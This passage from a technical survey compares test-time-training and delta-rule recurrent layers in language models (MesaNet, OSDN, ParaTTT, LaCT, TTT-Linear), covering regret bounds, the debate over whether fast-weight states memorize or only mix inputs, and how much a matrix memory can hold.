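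An earlier version of the layer updated the inverse at every token, which became numerically unstable with forgetting and could not run in parallel during training. MesaNet instead solves for (H + Λ)⁻¹q by conjugate gradients, which improves an approximate solution over repeated rounds, each multiplying a vector by H. The layer is gated linear attention if it runs no rounds. The arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and von Oswald and colleagues timed training with 15 and 30. The second matrix doubles the state if keys and values have the same size, but this adds less than 1% to the combined memory of the state and parameters. In models with 140 million to 1 billion parameters, MesaNet had lower perplexity than Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet with the same surrounding architecture. It still recalled facts from the context less well than a transformer.

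Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSDN*, look for a cheaper improvement. A single β sets the same learning rate for every channel of the key, though some channels may need larger corrections than others. OSDN gives each channel a multiplier, collected in a vector d:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(v − Sₜ₋₁k)(d ⊙ k)ᵀ

Optimization researchers call this rescaling of the gradient preconditioning. For a key of length one, the write corrects a fraction β Σⱼ dⱼkⱼ² of the error. The layer raises the multipliers of the channels in which the key was large if this fraction is below 1, and lowers them if it is above 1. The multipliers stay between 0.5 and 2. They depend only on the keys and β, so a program can compute them all before it starts writing to the state. A variant adds a gate that shrinks old multipliers when the text changes, without shrinking the state itself.

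OSDN adds only one vector per head to the state and hardly slowed the 340-million-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues tested. Accuracy at recalling facts from prompts of about 2,000 tokens rose from 15.0% to 19.8%, and from 14.5% to 21.8% when the prompt repeated its text. A side effect of the rescaling is that d ⊙ k usually points in a different direction from k, so a correction can also change associations whose keys are at right angles to k, which the ordinary delta rule doesn't change.

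### Small networks as memory

The small model in a TTT layer can be a matrix, which returns only linear functions of the query, or a two-layer network. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plain form of TTT-Linear, with a matrix memory, squared error and one gradient step per token, is the delta rule. It also explains that in TTT-MLP, the network version, the gradient steps change both the intermediate features computed from a key and the final mapping from features to values.

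This extra flexibility makes training slow. The chunked method for DeltaNet works because each new state is a linear function of the old one. In a two-layer network, each gradient depends nonlinearly on the weights from the previous step, so exact computation has to go token by token. TTT-MLP therefore divides the text into blocks, 16 tokens long by default, and computes every gradient in a block using the weights from the start of that block.

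The shortcut loses some of the delta rule's correction, even when the state is a matrix. In the two-key example, if both pairs fall in the first block, the layer computes both errors from an empty state. The error for k₂ is then 0 instead of −0.6, and the block writes (1, 0), as linear attention does. The layer would also add a fact more than once if it were repeated within a block. Smaller blocks reduce this problem but require more sequential steps.

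Titans, another design with a neural memory, keeps the blocks and adds momentum and weight decay. With momentum, each write combines the current gradient step with a fraction of the previous write. If the fraction is 0.9, a single step of size 1 leads to further writes of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 9. An unexpected token can therefore keep changing the memory for some time after the model has read it. Momentum requires storing a second set of numbers as large as the memory. Weight decay shrinks old content, as a decay gate does.

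LaCT uses blocks of thousands of tokens, which reduces the number of sequential steps much further. Within a block, no write can depend on the others, so LaCT adds ordinary attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. When Loo and colleagues removed the window from a 340-million-parameter LaCT model, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, compared with 26.6 for Gated DeltaNet. This was not the published design, but the result suggests that LaCT's good results depend heavily on its attention window.

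ParaTTT approximates the exact token-by-token steps for a two-layer memory. It guesses the gradients for the whole text, computes the weights they would produce, and uses those weights to recompute the gradients. Two rounds are usually enough for training, and the full model trains 4.9 times as fast as TTT-MLP. With 340 million parameters, ParaTTT had a perplexity of 25.5 on Wikipedia text and extracted 41.9% of the facts in SWDE. TTT-MLP scored 26.1 and 33.1%, only slightly better than Gated DeltaNet's 26.6 and 32.5%. A transformer reached 54.6% on SWDE. More accurate gradients may explain ParaTTT's lead over TTT-MLP, but ParaTTT also writes to its hidden layer differently. Loo and colleagues also trained only one model per configuration and did not match computation or state size.

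Several matrices can also form a nonlinear memory. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) presents SwiLA, a layer with several competing linear predictors for each entry of a value. The layer gives the largest updates to the predictors that best fit the new value, a procedure called online expectation-maximization (EM).

| Layer | Memory | Inner loss | Optimizer | Forgetting |
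|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | all pairs | squared error, weighted by similarity to the query | exact solution per query | none |
| Linear attention | matrix | −⟨Sk, v⟩ | one gradient step per token | none |
| Mamba-2 | matrix | −⟨Sk, v⟩ | one gradient step per token | decay gate |
| DeltaNet | matrix | squared error, latest pair | one gradient step per token | overwriting only |
| Gated DeltaNet | matrix | squared error, latest pair | one gradient step per token | decay gate |
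| Longhorn | matrix | squared error, latest pair | implicit step, diagonal approximation | decay set by the key |
| OSDN | matrix | squared error, latest pair | gradient step rescaled per channel | overwriting only |
| MesaNet | matrix, plus a record of keys | squared error, all pairs | conjugate gradients | lower weight for older pairs |
| TTT-MLP | two-layer network | squared error | gradient steps by block | overwriting only |
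| Titans | neural network | squared error | gradient steps by block, with momentum | weight decay |
| SwiLA | several matrices | misfit of a mixture of linear predictors | one online EM step per token | optional decay gate |

### What a regret bound promises

The theory of online learning offers guarantees for updates of this kind. They compare the learner's total loss with that of a comparator, a state that someone could pick afterwards with the whole text in hand. The difference is called regret. For a fixed comparator U and a text of T tokens,

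R(U) = Σₜ ℓₜ(Sₜ₋₁) − Σₜ ℓₜ(U)

Here ℓₜ(Sₜ₋₁) is the loss on pair t before the layer writes that pair to its state, so the learner can't lower this loss by copying an answer it has just received.

Martin Zinkevich published the standard analysis of online gradient descent in 2003. It follows the distance between the state and the comparator. If no gradient is larger than G, each step satisfies

‖Sₜ − U‖² ≤ ‖Sₜ₋₁ − U‖² − 2β[ℓₜ(Sₜ₋₁) − ℓₜ(U)] + β²G²

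Whenever the state does much worse than U on a pair, the step brings it closer to U. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so this can happen only to a limited extent. Adding up all the steps from an empty state gives

R(U) ≤ ‖U‖²/(2β) + βG²T/2

With the best constant β, the right-hand side is ‖U‖G√T. Dividing by T shows that the average excess loss per token is at most ‖U‖G/√T, so the bound halves when the text is four times as long. The result holds however the text was produced, even for hostile input, as long as the assumptions hold.

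In the two-key example, the comparator (1, −0.75) fits both pairs exactly and has squared length 1.5625. With β = 1, each write reduces the state's squared distance to the comparator by exactly the squared error on that pair. If the text repeats the two pairs in order, the squared errors are 1, 0.36, 0.13, 0.05 and so on, and their sum is at most 1.5625 however long the text is.

The general bound rests on five assumptions:

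- The loss is convex in the state, which means that the loss at a mixture of two states is never higher than the same mixture of their losses. This is true of a matrix with squared error but not of the networks in TTT-MLP, Titans and LaCT.
- The gradients stay below G. With keys of length one, the size of the gradient equals the size of the error, so the values and the state must both stay bounded.
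- A comparator of moderate size fits the text well. For two keys with a dot product of 0.99 and values of 1 and 0, the smallest exact comparator has a squared length of about 50.
- The step size is constant. If β varies from token to token, the same argument bounds a sum in which β multiplies each token's excess loss, so tokens with a small β hardly count.
- The update has no decay gate. With decay, the bound must include the penalty on the state's size.

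Trained layers do not meet all of these conditions. For example, the best constant β depends on the length of the text, but a trained layer computes β from the current token.

A fixed comparator is also a poor standard when facts change, because no single matrix can return both the old and the new value for one key. The comparator can instead be a sequence U₁, U₂, …, U_T. Its path length P = Σₜ‖Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁‖ (starting from t = 2) measures how far it moves in total. If D is the largest distance between the state and any comparator used in the argument, the bound becomes

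Σₜ ℓₜ(Sₜ₋₁) − Σₜ ℓₜ(Uₜ) ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2β) + βG²T/2

When P is zero, this has the same form as the fixed bound. In the two-key example, changing the value at k₁ from 1 to 2 moves the exact comparator from (1, −0.75) to (2, −1.5), which adds 1.25 to the path length. It would add only 1 if the keys were at right angles. With the best constant β, the average excess per token is at most G√((D² + 2DP)/T). This bound approaches zero only if P grows more slowly than T, so it does not guarantee that the average excess vanishes for a text that revises a fact every ten tokens.

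The best β also increases with P, so a text whose facts keep changing calls for a larger step than one whose facts are stable. The choice of β is therefore a tradeoff between revising stored facts and retaining them.

### Low regret with a lost fact

Regret counts the error on each pair only when the pair arrives. If the text mentions a fact only once, the error is counted before the layer has stored the fact, and regret does not increase if the layer later loses it.

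Suppose the first token supplies k₁ with value 1 and each of the next 1,000 tokens supplies k₂ with value 0. The delta rule with β = 1 makes errors of 1 and 0.6 on the first two tokens and none after that. Its total loss is 0.68 and the best comparator's is zero, so the average regret is about 0.0007 per token. Yet from the second write onwards, the state returns 0.64 for k₁ instead of 1, and further repeats of k₂ do not correct this.

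With a decay gate of 0.99 at each token, the total loss falls slightly, to 0.676, if the layer makes its prediction after the decay. But the value returned for k₁ falls below 0.0001, so the fact is effectively lost even though the loss is lower. MesaNet without forgetting would return almost exactly 1, provided Λ is small, because its loss still includes the first pair. If MesaNet used the same decay, the first pair would have a weight of only 0.00004 at the end, and even a slight penalty on the state's size could outweigh it.

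A changing comparator weakens the inference further, because the comparator may itself fit the current pair and have forgotten all the others. Regret provides evidence of memory when old pairs come back, because the state then incurs a loss on any it has forgotten. To test whether a model keeps rare facts, an experimenter has to query their keys directly. Even an average over all pairs could hide the error on a rare one. In the example without decay, the final state's squared error averaged over 1,001 pairs is only 0.00013.

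Guarantees about individual writes are weaker still. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) prove that a step of suitable size lowers the loss on the pair it was computed from, unless the gradient is already zero, but they note that this does not imply a steady fall in the cumulative loss. Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger result for OSDN. If its multipliers have low regret in their own learning problem and can correct almost all of the error at each write, then the ratio of the loss after a write to the loss before it, multiplied across writes, shrinks rapidly. But DeltaNet with β = 1 and unit-length keys already makes every such ratio zero, even when it damages earlier associations.

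### From the inner loss to the next token

A low inner loss also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The slow weights determine the keys and values, so they could make the inner loss zero on every text by setting all values to zero. The state would then stay empty, with zero regret, and contribute nothing. Outer training avoids this because it reduces the next-token loss. The inner loss only defines the write rule and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is not an additional training target. Outer training has to find keys, values and gates that make the writes useful.

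The choice of key-value pairs therefore matters as much as how well the layer fits them. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "Hakuna Matata" as an example. To predict "Matata" when the phrase appears again, the layer must have stored the value of "Matata" under a key computed from "Hakuna". A layer that takes both key and value from the same token does not store this pair. Most recurrent models solve this with a short convolution, which mixes each token's key with information from the few tokens before it, and their performance drops severely without it. Zhang and colleagues instead define the inner loss so that it pairs each value with the previous token's key. Either choice gives a valid regression problem with the same kind of regret bound.

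Zhou and colleagues measured both losses when they scaled up OSDN. They trained a DeltaNet and the OSDN variant with the extra gate, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The ratio of the inner loss after a write to the loss before it averaged 0.432 for DeltaNet and 0.265 for OSDN. A typical write therefore left 66% of the error itself in DeltaNet and 51% in OSDN. Perplexity was almost the same, at 14.28 for DeltaNet and 14.22 for OSDN. Recall from repeated prompts was 22.7% for DeltaNet and 21.7% for OSDN, a difference they attribute to noise. They state that their theorems concern only the inner loss and that a changing context would need a bound with a changing comparator.

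MesaNet's lower perplexity suggests that better inner optimization can help, although MesaNet also has a second matrix that DeltaNet lacks. In both cases, outer training had adapted the slow weights to the optimizer. Loo and colleagues instead changed the optimizer after training, running a 340-million-parameter ParaTTT model with more rounds of gradient refinement than the two it was trained with. Extra rounds generally bring the updates closer to the exact inner updates, but the model's predictions slowly got worse. A model trained with five rounds was much less sensitive to extra rounds, which suggests that the slow weights had adapted to the approximate updates used in training.

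## Does the state memorize, or only mix its inputs?

The derivations treat a state update as a step in learning which value belongs to which key. A trained model may use the update for something else, because outer training only reduces the next-token loss. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed Longhorn) argue that this happens in layers such as LaCT, which fit keys to values during inference. According to them, the inner updates only mix queries, keys and values in a way that helped reduce the loss during outer training, which makes the layers a learned form of linear attention rather than a memory of the pairs.

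This debate involves three separate claims:

1. The update has a linear-attention form. The state is a sum of products of two vectors, and the layer reads it by multiplying it with a query.
2. The state stores recoverable associations. A query that matches an earlier key returns something close to that key's value.
3. The state corrects errors. Each write depends on what the state already returns for the key and moves it towards the new value.

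Linear attention has the form of a memory and, when keys overlap little, stores associations that can be recovered. Proving that a layer is linear attention would therefore not prove that it has no memory. But as Song and Chen note, linear attention writes each key-value pair without comparing it to what the state already predicts, so it doesn't correct errors.

### Four observations against memorization

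Liu and colleagues tested a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, a smaller LaCT that predicts new views of a scene from photographs, and ViTTT, an image classifier. Their argument has four premises:

- If the state memorized pairs, fitting them more closely should improve predictions. Extra inner gradient steps lower the inner loss but make predictions worse.
- Training the layer to fit the pairs badly should do harm. After retraining with gradient ascent, which raises the inner loss, the language model's perplexity is 16.19, against 16.43 with descent.
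- If queries looked up stored pairs, removing them should do harm. Using each token's key in place of its query gives a perplexity of 16.18.
- A network fitted to keys can answer reliably only for queries that resemble keys. In a trained model, queries and keys have clearly different distributions.

The result with extra steps is weak evidence for two reasons. First, a lower inner loss in LaCT need not mean more accurate recall. The loss is the negative dot product, which keeps falling as the memory returns larger multiples of the right value, although LaCT limits this growth by rescaling its weights after each update. Second, Liu and colleagues added the steps to a finished model without retraining it, and they attribute the damage to this mismatch with training. This mismatch could also harm a model that does use its state as a memory.

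For the ascent test they did retrain the model, so the slow weights could adapt to the reversed updates. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) shows why reversing the updates may then make no difference to what the model computes. With a dot-product loss and a matrix that starts at zero, descent adds vkᵀ at each token and ascent subtracts it. The ascent state is the descent state multiplied by −1, so it contains the same associations. If a later layer reverses the sign of the output, the two models compute the same function.

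Hu proves that the symmetry also holds for a deeper memory if its final layer is linear and has no bias, and if that layer's starting weights change sign too. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the trained projections absorb the sign. Ascent can therefore match descent whether or not the state is a memory, so equal perplexity is not evidence against memorization. The symmetry guarantees only that equivalent solutions exist, not that two separately trained models will reach them.

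The squared error has no such symmetry. For a key of length one, an ascent step of size β makes the state return (1 + β) times the old value minus β times the new one. The step still stores the new value, with its sign reversed, but it magnifies old content that descent would have reduced. Hu trained a small classifier with this loss to recognize eight classes from 12 labelled examples. Over three runs, it averaged 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent, so most of the improvement over guessing (12.5%) remained without error correction.

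Hu also reversed the updates in trained models without retraining them, and tested the models on 100,303 token positions from *War and Peace*. In TTT-Linear with 760 million parameters, reversing the updates raised perplexity from 12.77 to 2,596, and freezing the fast weights raised it to 54.18. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 11.34 to 1,530 with reversed updates and to 50.56 with frozen fast weights. These models clearly depend on their updates and the direction of those updates. That alone does not show that the state is a memory, because a layer that only mixed its inputs would also fail if someone reversed or removed a part that the other layers had been trained to use.

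The result of replacing queries with keys is harder to explain, and Hu's symmetry does not cover it. A key used for reading still returns values stored under similar keys, so some lookup remains possible. But a single layer can no longer do the lookup needed for "Hakuna Matata", which requires writing to an address computed from the previous token and reading from one computed from the current token. The unchanged perplexity suggests that LaCT's fast weights do little of this kind of lookup on ordinary books. LaCT's attention window may do it instead, since the replacement affected only the output of the fast weights. The comparison does not include a run with frozen fast weights, which would have shown how much the language model relied on them.

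Liu and colleagues' own explanation is that LaCT's hidden layers change between writing and reading, so the same vector can produce one internal key when the layer writes and a different internal query when it reads. The explanation would not apply to a memory with fixed hidden layers.

The evidence that queries and keys are distributed differently comes from plots for the view-synthesis model, not the language model. The plots use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and aims to keep neighbours together. Such a plot can separate queries from keys even when retrieval works perfectly. For example, if every key had 0 as its last entry and every query had 10, the two groups would lie far apart, but the last entry would add nothing to the dot product of any query and key. A matrix memory would therefore return the same values as if all the last entries were 0. LaCT's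 memory is a nonlinear network, so unfamiliar inputs could matter more, but a plot can't show whether they do.

### What unrolling the updates proves

The positive half of the argument is a theorem. Suppose the memory is a network f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for its hidden layers and W is its final matrix. For any inner loss, the gradient for W is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by φ(k)ᵀ. One gradient step therefore adds gφ(k)ᵀ to W, where g is that slope times minus the step size. After t tokens, the output is

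yₜ = (W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢφᵢ₋₁(kᵢ)ᵀ)φₜ(qₜ)

The subscript on φ counts the writes that have already changed the hidden layers. The formula is the one for linear attention, with φ(k) as the key, g as the value, φ(q) as the query and W₀ as the starting state. Liu and colleagues extend it to updates with momentum, where each g becomes a weighted sum.

The theorem requires a linear final layer with no bias. The released TTT-Linear has a bias, so the theorem as stated does not cover it, although the bias can be rewritten as the weights for an extra key entry that always equals 1. A nonlinear final layer is a more serious exception.

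The theorem uses "linear attention" for a much broader class of layers than the name usually covers. Its gᵢ can depend on everything the layer has written so far, whereas the value in ordinary linear attention depends only on the token. With the squared error and a matrix memory, g is the scaled prediction error β(v − Sk), and the layer is DeltaNet. The theorem therefore applies to layers that store associations and correct errors, as well as to layers that only add. It also applies when the hidden layers change, in which case earlier text affects how the layer computes its keys and queries.

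LaCT uses the dot-product loss, so the g of its final layer is the scaled value, as in plain linear attention. However, LaCT also orthogonalizes its updates, rescaling each update matrix to act with roughly equal strength in every direction it affects. To express the state as a sum over pairs, Liu and colleagues orthogonalize each pair's product separately, which is not valid in general. Doubling a matrix leaves its orthogonalized version unchanged, so orthogonalizing the sum of two identical writes gives half the result of orthogonalizing each write and then adding them. LaCT still reads its state as linear attention does, but the combined effect of its writes is not a plain sum over pairs.

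Liu and colleagues then simplified LaCT step by step until it became plain linear attention. They trained a model at each stage and measured its perplexity on books with contexts of 32,000 tokens.

| Change, added to all those above it | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LaCT as published | 16.43 |
| Update only the memory's final layer | 15.93 |
| Stop normalizing the weights | 16.31 |
| Replace the network with a single matrix | 16.23 |
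| Remove the learned step size for each token | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove orthogonalization, leaving plain linear attention | 16.80 |

Plain linear attention has a perplexity 0.37 higher than the published design and 0.87 higher than the best variant. Nearly all of the 0.87 gap comes from removing orthogonalization, which raises perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80. Orthogonalization is also the operation that does not fit the sum over pairs. A single matrix with orthogonalized updates does better than the full design, so LaCT's deeper memory, momentum and learned step sizes seem to add little on this measure. The simpler versions can also process tokens in parallel, which made the layer up to four times as fast. But plain linear attention is itself an associative memory, so the small gap between it and LaCT does not show that LaCT lacks one.

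### Recovering what the state has stored

All of these comparisons between language models use perplexity, but models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in recall. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and a Gated DeltaNet, each with about 1.45 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. Their training losses were almost identical, at 2.3041 and 2.3042 nats. On three tests of finding facts in a supplied text, the transformer averaged 65.2% and Gated DeltaNet 37.0%. Equal perplexity after ascent or query replacement therefore does not show that retrieval was unaffected, and finding out whether a state stores associations requires testing recall directly.

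In *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a list of key-value pairs, writes it into eight memory vectors and then loses access to the list. It must answer a query for any one key using only those vectors, which contain 1,024 numbers in total. The model writes to the vectors by taking gradient steps on them, with its slow weights frozen, to reduce its loss in predicting the list token by token. Outer training optimizes the slow weights and the vectors' starting values to improve the model's answers after these steps.

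More steps improved retrieval. With 96 pairs, accuracy was 32.6% after one step, 34.2% after two and 88.4% after five. With 32 pairs, it rose from 86.9% after one step to 99.9% after five. A comparison model with the same memory size wrote to its memory with an ordinary pass through the network, and more passes over the list did not reliably improve its accuracy. At 32 pairs, its accuracy was 44.3% after one pass and 37.0% after five.

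These comparisons used the same number of steps in training and testing. Kuratov and colleagues also added steps at test time without retraining, as Liu and colleagues had done with LaCT, and in several models accuracy rose as the inner loss fell. The loss fell mainly on the values and hardly changed on the keys. This is a sensible use of limited space, because the query supplies the key and the model only has to return the value.

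So better inner optimization can improve memory, at least when the inner loss rewards keeping the text and outer training has prepared the model for such steps. Even in GradMem, the benefit varies across datasets. On short passages from SQuAD, a question-answering test, five steps raised accuracy from 38.1% to 54.9%, but a second step didn't help on bAbI, a set of questions about simple stories. On ordinary text, a second step lowered the next-token loss only from 2.92 to 2.91 nats.

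GradMem's success doesn't establish that TTT layers store associations, because its memory consists of input vectors to a transformer. Kuratov and colleagues also trained two models with TTT layers, TTT-Linear and LaCT, on the retrieval task. With 16 pairs, TTT-Linear answered 96.9% of queries correctly and LaCT 99.9%. With 64 pairs, they averaged 38.6% and 62.5%, with large differences between runs, and the best LaCT run reached 91.6%. These results show that models built from these layers can return the value for a requested key when outer training rewards it. LaCT's result is weaker evidence about its fast weights if the model also kept its attention window, which could find recent pairs alone. The scores don't fairly compare either model's efficiency with GradMem's, since TTT-Linear's state had about 17,000 numbers and LaCT's about 49,000.

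These were small four-layer models trained specifically for retrieval. A language model trained on web text may use the same layer differently, and the best evidence that LaCT does is still the experiment that replaced queries with keys. Repeating that experiment with a retrieval test instead of perplexity would be more informative.

### Correcting what the state has stored

A layer can store associations without revising them, so error correction needs separate evidence. TTT-Linear seems a natural place to look for it because its inner loss is a squared error, although the released code normalizes the memory's prediction before comparing it with the target. The normalization shifts and rescales the prediction's entries to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each by a trained gain and adds a trained offset.

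This changes the update more than one might expect. For a normalized prediction y and a target u, the squared error is

½‖y − u‖² = ½‖y‖² − ⟨y, u⟩ + ½‖u‖²

When all gains equal 1 and all offsets are 0, as at the start of outer training, every normalized prediction has the same length. The first and last terms are then constant, so only the dot product ⟨y, u⟩ affects the gradient. This removes the explicit subtraction of the old prediction, which distinguishes the delta rule from linear attention, except for a tiny remainder due to the constant that prevents division by zero. The subtraction can return if outer training makes the gains unequal or the offsets nonzero.

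In three trained models, Hu compared the length of the part of the gradient that came from the prediction with the length of the whole gradient. The ratio averaged 27% in TTT-Linear with 760 million parameters, 25% in the 1.3-billion-parameter version, and 32% in TTT-MLP. These ratios are not shares of a total, because the parts of a gradient can partly cancel.

Removing the prediction part of the gradient during inference raised perplexity from 12.77 to 13.15 in the smaller TTT-Linear model and from 11.34 to 11.68 in the larger one. Rescaling the remaining gradient to the full gradient's size made almost no difference (13.13 and 11.66), so smaller updates do not explain the increase. In the smaller model, removing the prediction part raised the loss by 0.03 nats per token, while freezing the fast weights raised it by 1.44.

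Even without the explicit subtraction, the remaining gradient still depends on the state, because the normalization removes from each write the component that points in the same direction as the current prediction. If the memory already returns a vector in the direction of the target, the write is close to zero, so the layer can still avoid some repetition. We therefore can't conclude that error correction contributes only 2% of the layer's value. Hu similarly notes that the experiment does not rule out that the remaining update can revise information.

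The conclusion is also limited because the test used only one book, *War and Peace*, which may have been in the training data, and Hu reset the state every 2,048 tokens. Removing the prediction part did little or no harm near the start of each window and generally more harm later, which would be consistent with accumulating errors. But the test did not include facts that were stated and later changed, and the perplexity comparison covered only two trained models, both TTT-Linear.

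Tang and colleagues trained models with different inner losses from the start. Their framework builds a TTT layer from interchangeable parts, so they could change the inner loss and keep everything else the same. With a matrix memory and 160 million parameters, the average next-token loss over five runs was 3.0381 nats for the squared error and 3.0379 for the dot product. At 410 million parameters, the losses were 2.7954 and 2.7934. Both differences are too small to show that either inner loss is better, although only the squared error subtracts what the memory already returns.

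But error correction had little chance to help in their setup. The step size began near 0.001, so a single write to a key of length one would initially correct only about a thousandth of the error, although outer training could increase the step size. The layer also updated in blocks of 256 tokens, so, as in TTT-MLP, no write could correct another in the same block. *Double-Take* (2026) raises a related concern about LaCT, which uses even larger blocks and so has to store many associations in each update.

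Simply increasing the initial step size did not solve the problem. Starting the step size β near 1 raised the loss of the 160-million-parameter model from 3.04 to 3.30 nats with the squared error, but only to 3.05 with the dot product. Tang and colleagues attribute the instability to the combined effect of the writes in a block. If three tokens in one block have the same key of length one and β is 1, each writes the full correction. Together they subtract the initial error three times, which leaves −2 times that error.

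Results from token-by-token updates suggest the opposite. Gated DeltaNet-2 did clearly worse on retrieval tests when Hatamizadeh and colleagues removed the subtraction. Both findings can be true if error correction matters most when it happens at every token and the test requires recalling specific facts.

Other parts of the TTT layer had clearer effects on average loss. In the 160-million-parameter model, a decay gate lowered it from 3.20 to 3.04 nats, and separate decay factors for each feature lowered it to 3.00. A fixed nonlinear function after the matrix lowered the average from 3.038 to 3.022 and helped in all five runs. Memories with two or more trained layers did worse, at 3.11 or above, and some diverged.

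Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to how gradient steps change a product of two matrices. With single numbers in place of matrices, the factors 2 and 3 represent the same memory as 6 and 1, since both pairs multiply to 6. But a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared factors, which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second. Outer training therefore has to find a memory that returns the right values and responds well to updates. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that LaCT improved when they updated only its final layer.

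Hu's only direct test of revision was a simulation of the plain update rules, without a trained model. The simulation writes a random value to a key with 128 entries, then writes a new random value to the same key. Each write uses a slightly different noisy copy of the key, as might happen when a text refers to the same thing in different words. The score is the returned vector's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. It is near 1 when the new value has replaced the old and 0 when the returned vector is equally similar to both.

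Linear attention scored almost exactly 0 at every noise level, because it kept both values with equal weight. The delta rule with β = 1 scored 0.999 without noise, 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 and 0.128 at 0.2. The two scores with noise are close to the average dot product of two copies of the key, which is about 0.76 at 0.05 and 0.16 at 0.2. Revising a fact therefore depends on how similar the slow weights can make the keys for its two mentions.

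Small steps also slow revision down. Suppose the text writes an old value r times under one key and then a new value r times, where the two values are at right angles and there is no noise. With q = (1 − β)ʳ, Hu derives a score of

(1 − q)/√(1 + q²)

A single write of each value gives a score of 1 when β = 1, but only 0.03 when β = 0.04, where it takes 58 writes of each to reach 0.9. In the smaller TTT-Linear model, the median of the step size times the squared key length ranged from 0.001 to 0.042 across layers. Under the plain delta rule, such small steps would make revision very slow. Hu warns against using these values to infer how quickly the trained model revises, because that model normalizes its predictions, updates in blocks and can change its keys from one mention to the next. Measuring its revision speed would require texts containing a fact, a later change to it and then a question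 about the current version.

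## Limited capacity and the loss of rarely mentioned facts

When a text mentions a fact only once, the layer writes it once. Every later token writes to the same matrix, and the delta rule compares each new value only with what the matrix already returns for that token's key. How well the matrix retains the fact depends on its size and on how the slow weights, set by outer training, process the tokens between the fact's mention and its later use.

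### How many associations a matrix can hold

If keys have d entries, at most d of them can be at right angles to one another, so a matrix can hold at most d associations without interference. It can also store overlapping keys exactly if no key is a weighted sum of the others, but at most d keys can meet this condition. *ATLAS* (2025) states a limit of order d as a proposition about matrix memories trained with squared error.

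With more than d keys, at least one is a weighted sum of others, and the matrix must return the same weighted sum of their values. Oh, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Integral DeltaNet*, give an example with three keys of length one in two dimensions, where k₁ = k₂ + k₃. The text first gives k₁ the value No, then gives k₂ and k₃ the value Yes. The model answers a query with whichever of the two value vectors has the larger dot product with the vector it returns. Because the state S is a matrix,

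Sk₁ = Sk₂ + Sk₃

If the vectors returned for k₂ and k₃ both favour Yes, so does their sum, and the answer for k₁ is wrong. The error rate is therefore at least 1/3 when the three queries are equally likely. Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet reach this minimum with the best possible gates. Linear attention can't weaken its first write, and the example gives No the longer vector, so it answers No to all three queries and gets two wrong.

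The lower bound holds for any layer that multiplies a single matrix S by the query, however the layer computed S. This includes MesaNet, which fits S by least squares, so a better inner optimizer would not remove the error.

Interference begins long before there are d keys, because trained keys need not be at right angles. Two random keys of length one with 128 entries typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.09, and keys computed from similar words probably overlap more. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that the noise in a value retrieved from linear attention grows in proportion to the number of pairs divided by d. Keys with more entries reduce this noise, but they don't help if the model represents two things almost identically, a problem that *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026)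 calls structural interference.

A language model can tolerate some noise, because it only needs the right token to score higher than the alternatives. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) points out that a matrix's capacity depends sharply on the standard of retrieval. By the looser standard, trained layers hold many more than d pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used multi-query associative recall, a test in which a model reads random key-value pairs and then gives the values for several keys. Models with four heads, each with a 16-by-16 state, retrieved about 32 pairs. Across three state sizes, linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, and accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew. For linear attention, adding parameters without enlarging the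 state made little difference.

They then trained single layers with the same state size as one layer of a 340-million-parameter language model. From a context with 4,096 pairs, the DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 and the linear attention layer 3,018. Because these layers were trained only on recall, the results measure how much such a state can hold. A language model may learn to keep far less in it.

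### How much of one early write survives

A simple calculation shows how quickly unrelated writes can erase an association. Suppose a text supplies the pair (k, v) once and then m other pairs, whose keys u₁, …, uₘ are random vectors of length one. With β = 1, each write multiplies the old content by I − uuᵀ. A query for k then returns v multiplied by

kᵀ(I − u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − u₂u₂ᵀ)…(I − uₘuₘᵀ)k

plus whatever the later pairs have added. The average of uuᵀ over random directions is I/d, so each write shrinks the old value by a factor of 1 − 1/d on average. The expected surviving share is

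(1 − 1/d)ᵐ

A decay gate that stays at α multiplies this by αᵐ. For keys with 128 entries, the result is:

| Later writes | No decay | α = 0.999 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78% | 75% | 56% |
| 128 | 37% | 32% | 10% |
| 512 | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |

The query also returns parts of the later values. If these values are random vectors of length one and there is no decay, the squared length of this noise averages 1 − (1 − 1/d)ᵐ. After 128 writes, the query returns about 0.37v plus noise of length 0.8. Linear attention would return all of v plus noise of length 1. Linear attention therefore has less noise relative to the stored value for an old pair, but the delta rule returns the newest pair exactly.

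Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar pattern when they trained small layers to copy random tokens. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. Linear attention did slightly better on the first 16. At equal state size, the layers differed by only about 6% in the total number of tokens they copied, so the delta rule mainly changed which tokens a layer kept.

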